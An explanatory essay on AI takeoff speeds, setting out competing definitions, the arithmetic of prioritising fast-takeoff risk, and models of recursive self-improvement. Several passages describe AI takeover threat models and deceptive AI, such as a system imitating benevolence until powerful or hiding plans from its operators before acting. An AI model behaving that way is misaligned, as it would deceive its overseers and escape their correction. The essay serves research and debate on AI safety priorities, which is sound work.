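# The case for putting fast-takeoff scenarios first in AI safety

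## What a fast takeoff is and where the worry came from

In writing on AI risk, a takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than people in almost every field. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months. A gradual takeoff, which many sources call "slow" or "soft", lasts years or decades. Some researchers think a fast takeoff is much more likely to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They conclude that safety work should focus on fast takeoffs first, even though they are harder to influence.

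That conclusion depends heavily on what "fast" means, and people use the word in incompatible ways. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) set out to compile the existing definitions after many confusing conversations. People would argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff, but when pressed for specifics, they would describe something quite different from what Barnett had thought they meant.

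### Arrival, duration and jumps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of much of the later vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the question of when human-level AI will arrive from the question of how long the takeoff will last once it begins. Researchers call the first question "timelines". A short timeline does not by itself imply a short takeoff, since someone might expect human-level AI within a few years and then decades of slow improvement. Someone might also expect human-level AI only in the distant future, or have no view on the date, and still feel sure that progress beyond that level will be very quick.

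Speed is also easy to confuse with discontinuity, a jump in capability well above the previous trend. Steady growth can be frighteningly fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy case in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Although the growth rate stays constant, the AI's climb from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper about some benchmark in a third-tier journal, while its climb from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

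The researcher Tom Davidson has made a serious forecast that follows the same pattern. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the same blog, reports that he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. No step in this forecast requires a break in the trend.

Some of the confusion arises because many writers use "slow" to mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI at each stage helps build the next, whereas if progress comes in one sharp jump, developers probably made little serious use of AI in their own work until near the end. The post presents this only as a weak expectation, but it is enough to show that "slow"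 and "smooth" are not interchangeable.

### Three definitions and a two-year takeoff

Besides Bostrom's, two other definitions are often used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave one in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. The other is a test from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes his test and compares it with economic history.

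| Definition | Yardstick | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Calendar time | Minutes, hours or days | Months or years ("moderate") | Decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Calendar time | Days, weeks or months | None | Years or decades |
| Christiano, as quoted by AI Impacts | World economic output | Output doubles within one year, with no complete four-year doubling before that | None | Output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year |

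Even the two definitions based on calendar time differ. Bostrom would call a six-month takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast. They also use different endpoints. Bostrom's is "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's is the point when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or does almost all economically productive work, which could come a good deal earlier. The starting point matters too. In Davidson's forecast, the takeoff is gradual and lasts about four years if measured from when AI can do 20% of jobs. Measured from 100%, it takes less than a year and may well be fast.

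Christiano's test differs in that it depends on the years before the takeoff as much as on the takeoff itself. The test is whether weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful AI exists. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would be an unprecedented upheaval, and even a takeoff that is "slow" in his sense could be over very quickly by ordinary standards.

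Suppose AI reaches human level on the first of January and is far beyond people in almost every field two years later. World output grows by 25% in the first year and 30% in the second, then doubles in the third. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it a slow one.

Under Christiano's definition, whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends on earlier economic growth, so two takeoffs can be classified differently even if the AI systems are identical throughout both. Suppose weaker AI had done little for the economy, and output grew at an ordinary 3% in each of the two years before the takeoff. In that case, output rises by only 72% over the four years before the doubling year. No four-year doubling has come first, so the takeoff is fast. If weaker AI had instead pushed growth to 15% and then 20% in those two earlier years, output would rise by 124%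 over the same four years, and the takeoff would be slow.

So a forecaster who is nearly certain of the 3% story should give a fast takeoff a very high probability on Christiano's test and a very low one if "fast" is defined by calendar time. The definition also affects estimates of danger. People would have some time to test and repair systems in a two-year takeoff but almost none in one that lasts a few days, so fast takeoffs will probably look less deadly on average if the definition includes two-year ones than if it stops at months. A probability of a fast takeoff, or of catastrophe given one, therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

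Some researchers think economic output is the wrong thing to watch. *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates* argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters, and that it could come years before growth speeds up. In one of its scenarios, a government and a leading technology company requisition the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow on Christiano's test, even though people lost control long before.

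The same essay proposes to define slowness by conditions before the point of no return: whether people can learn from smaller failures, whether the AI systems differ from one another, how widely people fear the risk, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has already become. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it is less precise, as the essay concedes. It also includes the supposed benefits of a slow takeoff. If a slow takeoff is defined as one with plenty of warning, then slow takeoffs bring warning by definition. Defining slowness by calendar time is cruder, but it leaves open whether slow takeoffs bring warning.

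### Alignment and decisive strategic advantage

The speed of a takeoff would hardly matter if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend. The usual fear is that a powerful AI would be indifferent to people rather than malicious. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) points out that human survival takes scarce resources, which a powerful AI could use for other things. It adds that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would keep it from reaching its goals. If so, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

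During a takeoff, the AI may also be changing as it grows. A self-modifying AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. Yudkowsky and colleagues see some hope because most goals should be stable, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. But this holds only if the AI can correctly predict what its changes will do, and the same stability protects bad goals as well as good ones.

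A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is enough power for an actor, or a set of AI systems, to take over the world if it tried. It is linked to takeoff speed because a lead in time can become a lead in power. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and found that the nearest rival trailed the leader by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasted a few days, even a one-month lead would let the leading project finish before its rival began, but if it lasted several decades, a rival five years behind would be well into its own takeoff before the leader finished.

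Intermediate cases are less obvious, but a takeoff longer than a few days could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead of the next. The leading AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. A six-month lead, ordinary by historical standards, could therefore be enough for the leader to disable every competitor permanently.

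An AI could itself hold such an advantage. Nobody would then be able to correct it if it were misaligned. Even an aligned AI would use its power for the people who direct it, which may alarm everyone else.

### From Good's proviso to the present

The idea is about as old as the computer. In a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".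 The term now means the accelerating progress that follows when AI improves its own ability to improve AI. Such progress could cause a takeoff, but how long the takeoff would last is a separate question.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It acknowledges the danger when it says that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

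Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the proviso into a research programme. They called their goal "Friendly AI", a forerunner of alignment. It meant AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that diminishing returns would tend to slow self-improvement as the easiest gains ran out. They still thought the first AI able to do AI research at a human level might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

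The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better ones, and demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large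 community. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because the two cases differed in how quickly the output of the process feeds back in as its input.

They were arguing about whether one project or machine could get far ahead of all the others, as well as how fast takeoff would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky went back to Good's paragraph and recast the problem as one of returns on reinvested intelligence. Bostrom then wrote a book on the idea and judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

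By 2018, when Christiano restated the gradual view in a post called "Takeoff Speeds", the two sides had moved closer together than their labels suggest. Hanson had expected a transition over decades, much like the Industrial Revolution, while Christiano expected world output to double in four years and later in one. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length around the end of 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why takeoff speed mattered to people choosing what to work on. A gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and win governments' support, whereas a fast one would require alignment theory to be finished in advance and without experiments. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already based advice about research priorities on much the same contrast.

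More recent work also covers problems other than alignment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources beyond Earth, and the effect of AI on how well societies reason together. It warns that an intelligence explosion would require decisions on all of these problems far faster than human institutions are built to make them.

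## Three versions of the argument and the arithmetic behind them

Written out in steps, the case for putting fast takeoffs first looks like this:

1. A fast takeoff has a probability, p, that is too large to ignore.
2. Catastrophe is much more likely if the takeoff is fast (probability f) than if it is gradual (probability s).
3. So a large part of the total danger, perhaps most of it, lies in fast takeoffs.
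4. Work on fast takeoffs lowers the total danger by more than the same amount of work on gradual ones.
5. So safety work should aim at fast takeoffs first.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps if the numbers are high enough. Step 5 follows from step 3 only with the help of step 4, which is easy to leave out. People also argue for the conclusion in different ways, so an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

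### Who argues what

The simplest version of the argument, and the one MIRI usually makes, is that a fast takeoff is likely. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Critics replied that this had not been true of chess, essay writing or code. But if the claim is right about AI in general, people who prepare for a fast takeoff are just preparing for what they expect to happen.

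On the risk-share version, a fast takeoff may be unlikely, but it would be so much deadlier than a gradual one that most of the danger still lies there. MIRI doesn't seem to have made this claim explicitly in any text, and it fits badly with what MIRI's defenders say. Most of the danger can lie in an unlikely scenario only if the likely one is fairly safe. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one defender wrote that most of its points also hold in a slow takeoff, and another reply doubted that two extra years of testing would be enough to save anyone. If both kinds of takeoff are almost sure to end in catastrophe, each one's share of the danger is roughly equal to its probability.

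*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* comes closest to stating the risk-share version. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. The essay argues that if this loop works for alignment, people probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly work on cases where the loop fails. A fast takeoff is one such case, since the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try. But the essay doesn't count it among the most robust ways for the loop to fail. Other ways it can fail include training that hides problems instead of fixing them, and harms that take decades to appear, as with leaded petrol. These could happen in a gradual takeoff, where they would raise s. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think most of the danger lies in gradual takeoffs.

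The early-work version doesn't depend on how the danger is divided. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to bring much wider concern about safety, and with it perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know more about the kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. A fast takeoff would leave little time for any of this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that an extra piece of research today probably has a much larger effect if the takeoff is fast, and describe research on fast takeoffs as a hedge.

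*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* draws a similar contrast. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. In a slow one, many alignment problems turn up early in ordinary AI systems, and industry works on them for its own reasons. For a slow takeoff, the post recommends identifying the parts of the problem that industry will neglect and helping with those. It doesn't conclude that everyone should prepare for the fast case.

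### The risk share

The total probability of catastrophe is the sum of two products, one for each kind of takeoff:

total = pf + (1 − p)s

The risk share is the part of this total that comes from fast takeoffs:

risk share = pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

It passes one half when pf is greater than (1 − p)s. Dividing both sides by ps gives the condition

f/s > (1 − p)/p

In words, a fast takeoff must be deadlier than a gradual one by a larger factor than it is less likely.

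Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that p = 0.3, f = 0.8 and s = 0.2. Out of 100 possible futures, 30 have a fast takeoff, and 24 of those end in catastrophe. The other 70 have a gradual takeoff, and 14 of those end in catastrophe. A fast takeoff is less than half as likely as a gradual one in this example, but it accounts for 24 of the 38 catastrophes, a risk share of 63%. The condition is also met, since f/s is 4 and (1 − p)/p is about 2.33.

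The share is quite sensitive to p. The table keeps f at 0.8 and s at 0.2.

| p | f/s needed for a share above one half | Risk share if f = 0.8 and s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 94% |

So the "unlikely but deadly" argument works only if a fast takeoff is not too unlikely. With these values of f and s, it has to be more than 20% likely to account for most of the danger.

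Since f can't be more than 1, the share can pass one half only if s is below p/(1 − p), which is about 0.43 when p is 0.3 and about 0.11 when p is 0.1. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, and thinks a gradual one has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, can't consistently believe that most of the danger lies in fast takeoffs, however deadly they are. In the main example, raising s from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts the share from 63% to 33%, so a very pessimistic view of AI in general is a poor basis for the risk-share version.

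Few people have published figures that could go into the formula. In an online discussion, one critic of *The Problem* made a quick guess that AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. Someone who takes both cases seriously might have a similar ratio in mind. If f/s is 3, the share exceeds one half when p is above 25%.

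The closest thing to a direct estimate of the share comes from a 2020 survey answered by 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The average answer for each of the five named scenarios, including this one, was between 15% and 18%, which on its face is far below one half.

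But the scenario is narrower than a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff might also end with several AI systems seizing power together, or with a war, and the survey counted those separately. The share of the risk that respondents assigned to fast takeoffs could therefore have been much higher than 18%. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The survey is weak evidence that most researchers did not attribute most of the risk to the classic version of a fast takeoff, and it is now several years old.

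### Why a large share does not settle priority

Even if the risk share is 63%, it doesn't follow that the next researcher should work on fast takeoffs. That depends on how much of the danger the work would remove, and the share measures only how much danger there is.

Call the fall in f from one unit of work Δf, and the fall in s from one unit of work Δs. A unit might be a year of one researcher's time. If the work helps only in the kind of takeoff it is meant for, its effect on the total is

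- p × Δf for work on fast takeoffs
- (1 − p) × Δs for work on gradual takeoffs

Now suppose that one unit of work could lower f by 1 percentage point or s by 3. With p = 0.3, work on fast takeoffs lowers the total probability of catastrophe by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points, and work on gradual takeoffs lowers it by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. Work on gradual takeoffs therefore reduces the risk seven times as much, even though most of the danger is in fast ones.

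The two are equally good when Δf/Δs equals (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here. So work has to be 2.33 times as effective in the fast case to break even. If a unit of work on the slow case lowers s by 3 points, a unit on the fast case would have to lower f by 7.

This is the same 2.33 as in the condition for the risk share, which makes the two conditions easy to confuse. The risk-share condition compares how deadly the two kinds of takeoff are, while this one compares how much work helps in each. They agree only if a unit of work removes the same fraction of the danger in both. If it removed a tenth, for example, f would fall by 8 points and s by 2, so work on the fast case would reduce overall risk by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the slow case. People who argue that most of the work should go where most of the danger is are assuming something like this equal fraction, usually without saying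 so.

The risk share does limit what work can achieve. Removing all the danger from fast takeoffs would lower the total by 24 points, compared with 14 for gradual ones. At 3 points per unit, seven units of work would bring s to zero, though in practice the returns would fall long before that. The share therefore matters more to someone planning a whole field's work over decades than to someone choosing their next project.

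Δf may be smaller than Δs because technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so research on a situation that allows no trials will probably achieve less per unit of work. But Δs may also be small, because companies will test and fix their systems during a gradual takeoff anyway. Extra work helps there only if ordinary engineering would have fallen just short, and someone might think such cases are very rare.

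But a gradual takeoff may not go well by default. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that slow takeoffs are safer on the whole, but that researchers shouldn't mostly neglect them in favour of fast ones. Some of the benefits of a slow takeoff depend on institutions noticing problems and acting on them, which, according to the essay, will take significant competence, luck or both. If that is right, work could lower s even when s is already well below f.

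The same arithmetic has come up in a forum argument about whether people who plan for slow takeoffs are flinching from the hard case. One commenter thought they were, arguing that we live in one particular world and that if survival in it is hard, people should face that instead of hoping for an easier one. Someone replied that nobody knows which world we live in. Suppose a gradual takeoff has an 80% chance of happening and a fast one has a 20% chance. Plan A has a 50% chance of working if the takeoff is gradual and no chance if it is fast, while plan B has a 5% chance either way. Plan A then gives a 40% chance of survival, and plan B gives 5%.

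Even a plan that was certain to work in a fast takeoff, and useless otherwise, would give only a 20% chance of survival. The numbers are invented, and plan A is better mainly because its chance of working in a gradual takeoff is ten times plan B's. If that chance were 6% instead of 50%, plan B would be slightly better. The example also assumes that nobody survives without a plan. If s is 0.2, people already have an 80% chance of surviving a gradual takeoff, and no plan could add 50 points to that. The reply still answers the complaint, because putting effort into a likelier and easier scenario can be the best way to survive, without assuming that the hard scenario won't happen.

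### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes in order to decide where effort will do the most good often split the value of extra work into three factors. For takeoffs they look like this:

- **Importance** is the amount of danger in the scenario, which is pf for fast takeoffs and (1 − p)s for gradual ones.
- **Tractability** is the fraction of that danger that a given increase in the total amount of work would remove, say an increase of 1%.
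- **Neglectedness** is how little work the scenario would otherwise receive. The less there is, the larger the percentage that one extra unit adds.

Multiplying the three gives the fall in the total probability of catastrophe, as before. The risk share compares the two kinds of takeoff only on importance. In the running example, the fast case scores higher on importance, 0.24 to 0.14, a factor of about 1.7. But lowering f from 80% to 79% removes only 1.25% of the danger in fast takeoffs, while lowering s from 20% to 17% removes 15% of the danger in gradual ones. The proportional reduction is therefore 12 times as large in the gradual case, and dividing 12 by 1.7 gives that case's sevenfold advantage.

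Someone who holds the early-work version would reject the figures of 1 and 3 points. Suppose a gradual takeoff would attract ten times as much work as a fast one. One extra unit of work would then increase the total by ten times as large a percentage in the fast case. For the gradual case to keep its factor of 12, a 1% increase in work would have to remove 120 times as large a fraction of the danger there as in the fast case. That could be true if almost nothing helps in a fast takeoff, but it needs an argument.

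In the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, a reader asked whether their conclusion depended on how hard alignment is in each kind of takeoff. The reply was that this should make only a modest difference. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust, so it was better to spread one's belief over a wide range of difficulties. It was also better, according to the reply, to measure the amount of work on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. This tends to make extra work worth more in neglected scenarios, where there is less of it.

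In a simple version of this idea, suppose every doubling of the total work lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same number of points, in either kind of takeoff. The value of an extra unit is then inversely proportional to the amount of work already being done. If a gradual takeoff attracts 100 times as much work as a fast one, the extra unit lowers f by 100 times as many points as it would lower s. The break-even is only 2.33 at p = 0.3, so the fast case easily takes priority, and it still would at p = 0.02, where the break-even is 49. The risk share doesn't affect this calculation, and p hardly matters unless it is as low as about 1%.

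The result depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Doubling the work might achieve far less in a fast takeoff, or the extra work in a gradual one might come too late or go to the wrong problems. But the calculation does show that the largest disagreement is over how much the work would achieve. Δf was a third of Δs in the earlier example and is 100 times Δs here, a 300-fold difference, while moving p from 0.05 to 0.8 in the table changes the break-even by a factor of only 76. People can argue at length about the probability of a fast takeoff and still disagree about what to work on, because they differ on what the work would accomplish.

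### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that avoiding catastrophe is equally good in both kinds of takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this assumption in a closely related debate about whether to focus on scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated soon. People prioritise those scenarios for much the same reasons as they prioritise fast takeoffs, namely that they are more neglected and more likely to end in AI takeover. Forethought sets aside how probable each scenario is and asks how much good people could do within it, which it says depends partly on how well the future would go if they avoided a takeover.

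Two contributors separately estimated that the future would be 1.29 and 1.54 times as valuable if full automation came by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a few people are more likely to seize extreme power if automation comes early. By these estimates, work aimed at 2027 must reduce takeover risk 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally worthwhile. If gradual takeoffs had the same advantage over fast ones, which is only a supposition, the break-even in the running example would rise from 2.33 to about 3.0 or 3.6.

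Forethought doesn't put much weight on the numbers, and admits that the same exercise on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario ahead. Both contributors rated 2045 well below 2035, so more time isn't always better in these estimates. Forethought suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on the shorter timelines, where a shortage of talent is the main problem. It suggests that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. The best takeoff speed to focus on probably also depends on what a person can contribute, since a unit of one person's work may do the most good in a fast takeoff while a unit of another person's money may do more in a gradual one.

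The formula also treats p as fixed, but some decisions might change it. In the running example, lowering p by 1 percentage point would lower the total probability of catastrophe by 0.6 points, because it moves 1 point of probability from a scenario with an 80% chance of catastrophe to one with a 20% chance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it may be reasonable for technical safety researchers to assume a fast takeoff, since early work matters most in that scenario. They call the same assumption a mistake for people choosing a strategic direction, because that choice may itself make a fast takeoff more or less likely.

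## How likely a fast takeoff is

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the next round faster or more cheaply.

The loop doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, or even an acceleration. If each discovery makes the next one harder by more than better AI can offset, progress will slow down even with AI doing all the work. So to estimate p, we need to know roughly how strong the loop is and how long each cycle takes.

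### Returns on better AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes.

While people supply most of the effort, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. After the crossover, when the system drives most of its own improvement, optimization power grows with the system's own ability. Disagreements about takeoff speed are often about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant from then on, doubling the system's intelligence doubles its rate of improvement, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each month.

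Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the problem as one of returns on investment, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on improving its own thinking. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the Chicago pile, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

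Growth was that slow only because the pile relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had given the same k alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast, with no larger gain per cycle. Yudkowsky didn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, but the example shows that the length of a cycle can matter as much as the return on it.

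He sketched what different values of k might mean for AI. If k is below 1, improvement peters out, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. If k is a little above 1, AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.

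Yudkowsky then argued that k is well above 1, partly on evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that large gains in intelligence don't always get exponentially harder. He added that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, while an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He called his sketch of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it does little to establish a value for k.

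### Ten doublings of software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the question more precise in 2025. They considered a case where AI takes over research on AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods, while computing power stays fixed. Software efficiency doubles when the same ability takes half as much computing power. Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

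It takes only a few steps to get from r to the length of a takeoff:

1. One doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 2 that is about 1.41, or 41% more research than people and AI have ever done.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After a doubling, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast.
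4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, which is Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and at r = 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

For example, if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 60 months at r = 1, about 38 at r = 1.2 and about 20 at r = 2. The table adds two cases that start faster.

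| r | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling takes 2 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 148 months | 49 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 7 months | 3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a basic measure by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, at roughly nine months each, so ten is slightly more than the algorithmic progress of those seven years. Nobody knows whether ten doublings would carry AI from human level to far beyond it. If five were enough, the 60 months at r = 1 would become 30.

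In the table, r = 1 does not separate fast takeoffs from gradual ones, although much of the discussion treats it as the dividing line. With a first doubling of six months, even r = 2 gives a takeoff of almost two years, which is too long to count as fast if "fast" means months. With a first doubling of one month, the takeoff is over in ten months at r = 1, without any acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly concludes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that higher baseline productivity can speed up research without making it self-amplifying.

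The speed of the first doubling therefore matters a great deal. Software has recently doubled about every nine months, so a one-month doubling would require research to go about nine times as fast as its average since 2019. Full automation might add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the current few thousand. If progress rose in proportion to their number, it would speed up at least several hundredfold. It would be surprising if it did, since copies would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. But even a small fraction of that increase would be enough for a ninefold speed-up. The same problems would also weaken later acceleration, but a takeoff that started this fast would need hardly any further acceleration.

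The simple model also assumes that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the amount of useful research. Cunningham and colleagues explain why it might not. AI systems might lack the judgement to choose good research directions, so work would have to wait for human researchers. Experiments also need computing power, and training needs data. If better AI can't substitute for these, each improvement in AI will speed up research less than the one before.

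Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration uses elasticities, the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways: they make new ideas easier or harder to find, and they make the AI doing the searching more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1. In the simple model, the first is 1 − 1/r and the second is 1, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when r does. If shortages of chips or judgement weakened the contribution of AI researchers, the second elasticity would fall. A fall of a sixth would stop the acceleration at r = 1.2, while at r = 2 it would take a fall of half.

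Good thought an explosion would follow "unquestionably" once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reject that inference, because progress could still slow down under full automation if returns diminish strongly. No value of r above 1 can last forever. At r = 2 in the illustration, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months, which is impossible, so returns must eventually fall. A fast takeoff only requires them to stay high for long enough.

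### Whether a weaker version comes first

The gradualists start from how technology usually develops. Yudkowsky's "k slightly above 1" was meant as a rough version of Hanson's view. On this view, the world is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, yet world output has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate. Any single AI would be tiny next to an economy of billions of people, so most AI progress would still come from that economy. As AI got cheaper and did more of the work, growth would gradually speed up, and Hanson forecast that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

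Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) relies on few assumptions to argue for a slower takeoff. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people want the invention and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will probably build that first. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research and changed the economy, so when the excellent AI arrives, the world will be changing quickly and people will have had some practice dealing with AI that improves AI.

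Yudkowsky replied that a technical forerunner can exist without having even a fraction of the later system's effect. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. An AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act immediately, so behaviour would change abruptly even though the ability had improved smoothly. He also expected regulation to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, so their effects wouldn't appear in economic output before the powerful systems arrived.

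Yudkowsky's favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the argument in terms of neurons. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with fairly unremarkable results. It roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and people, who went on to build spaceships. Similarly, most increases in the size of AI systems may have unremarkable results before one produces a large jump in ability.

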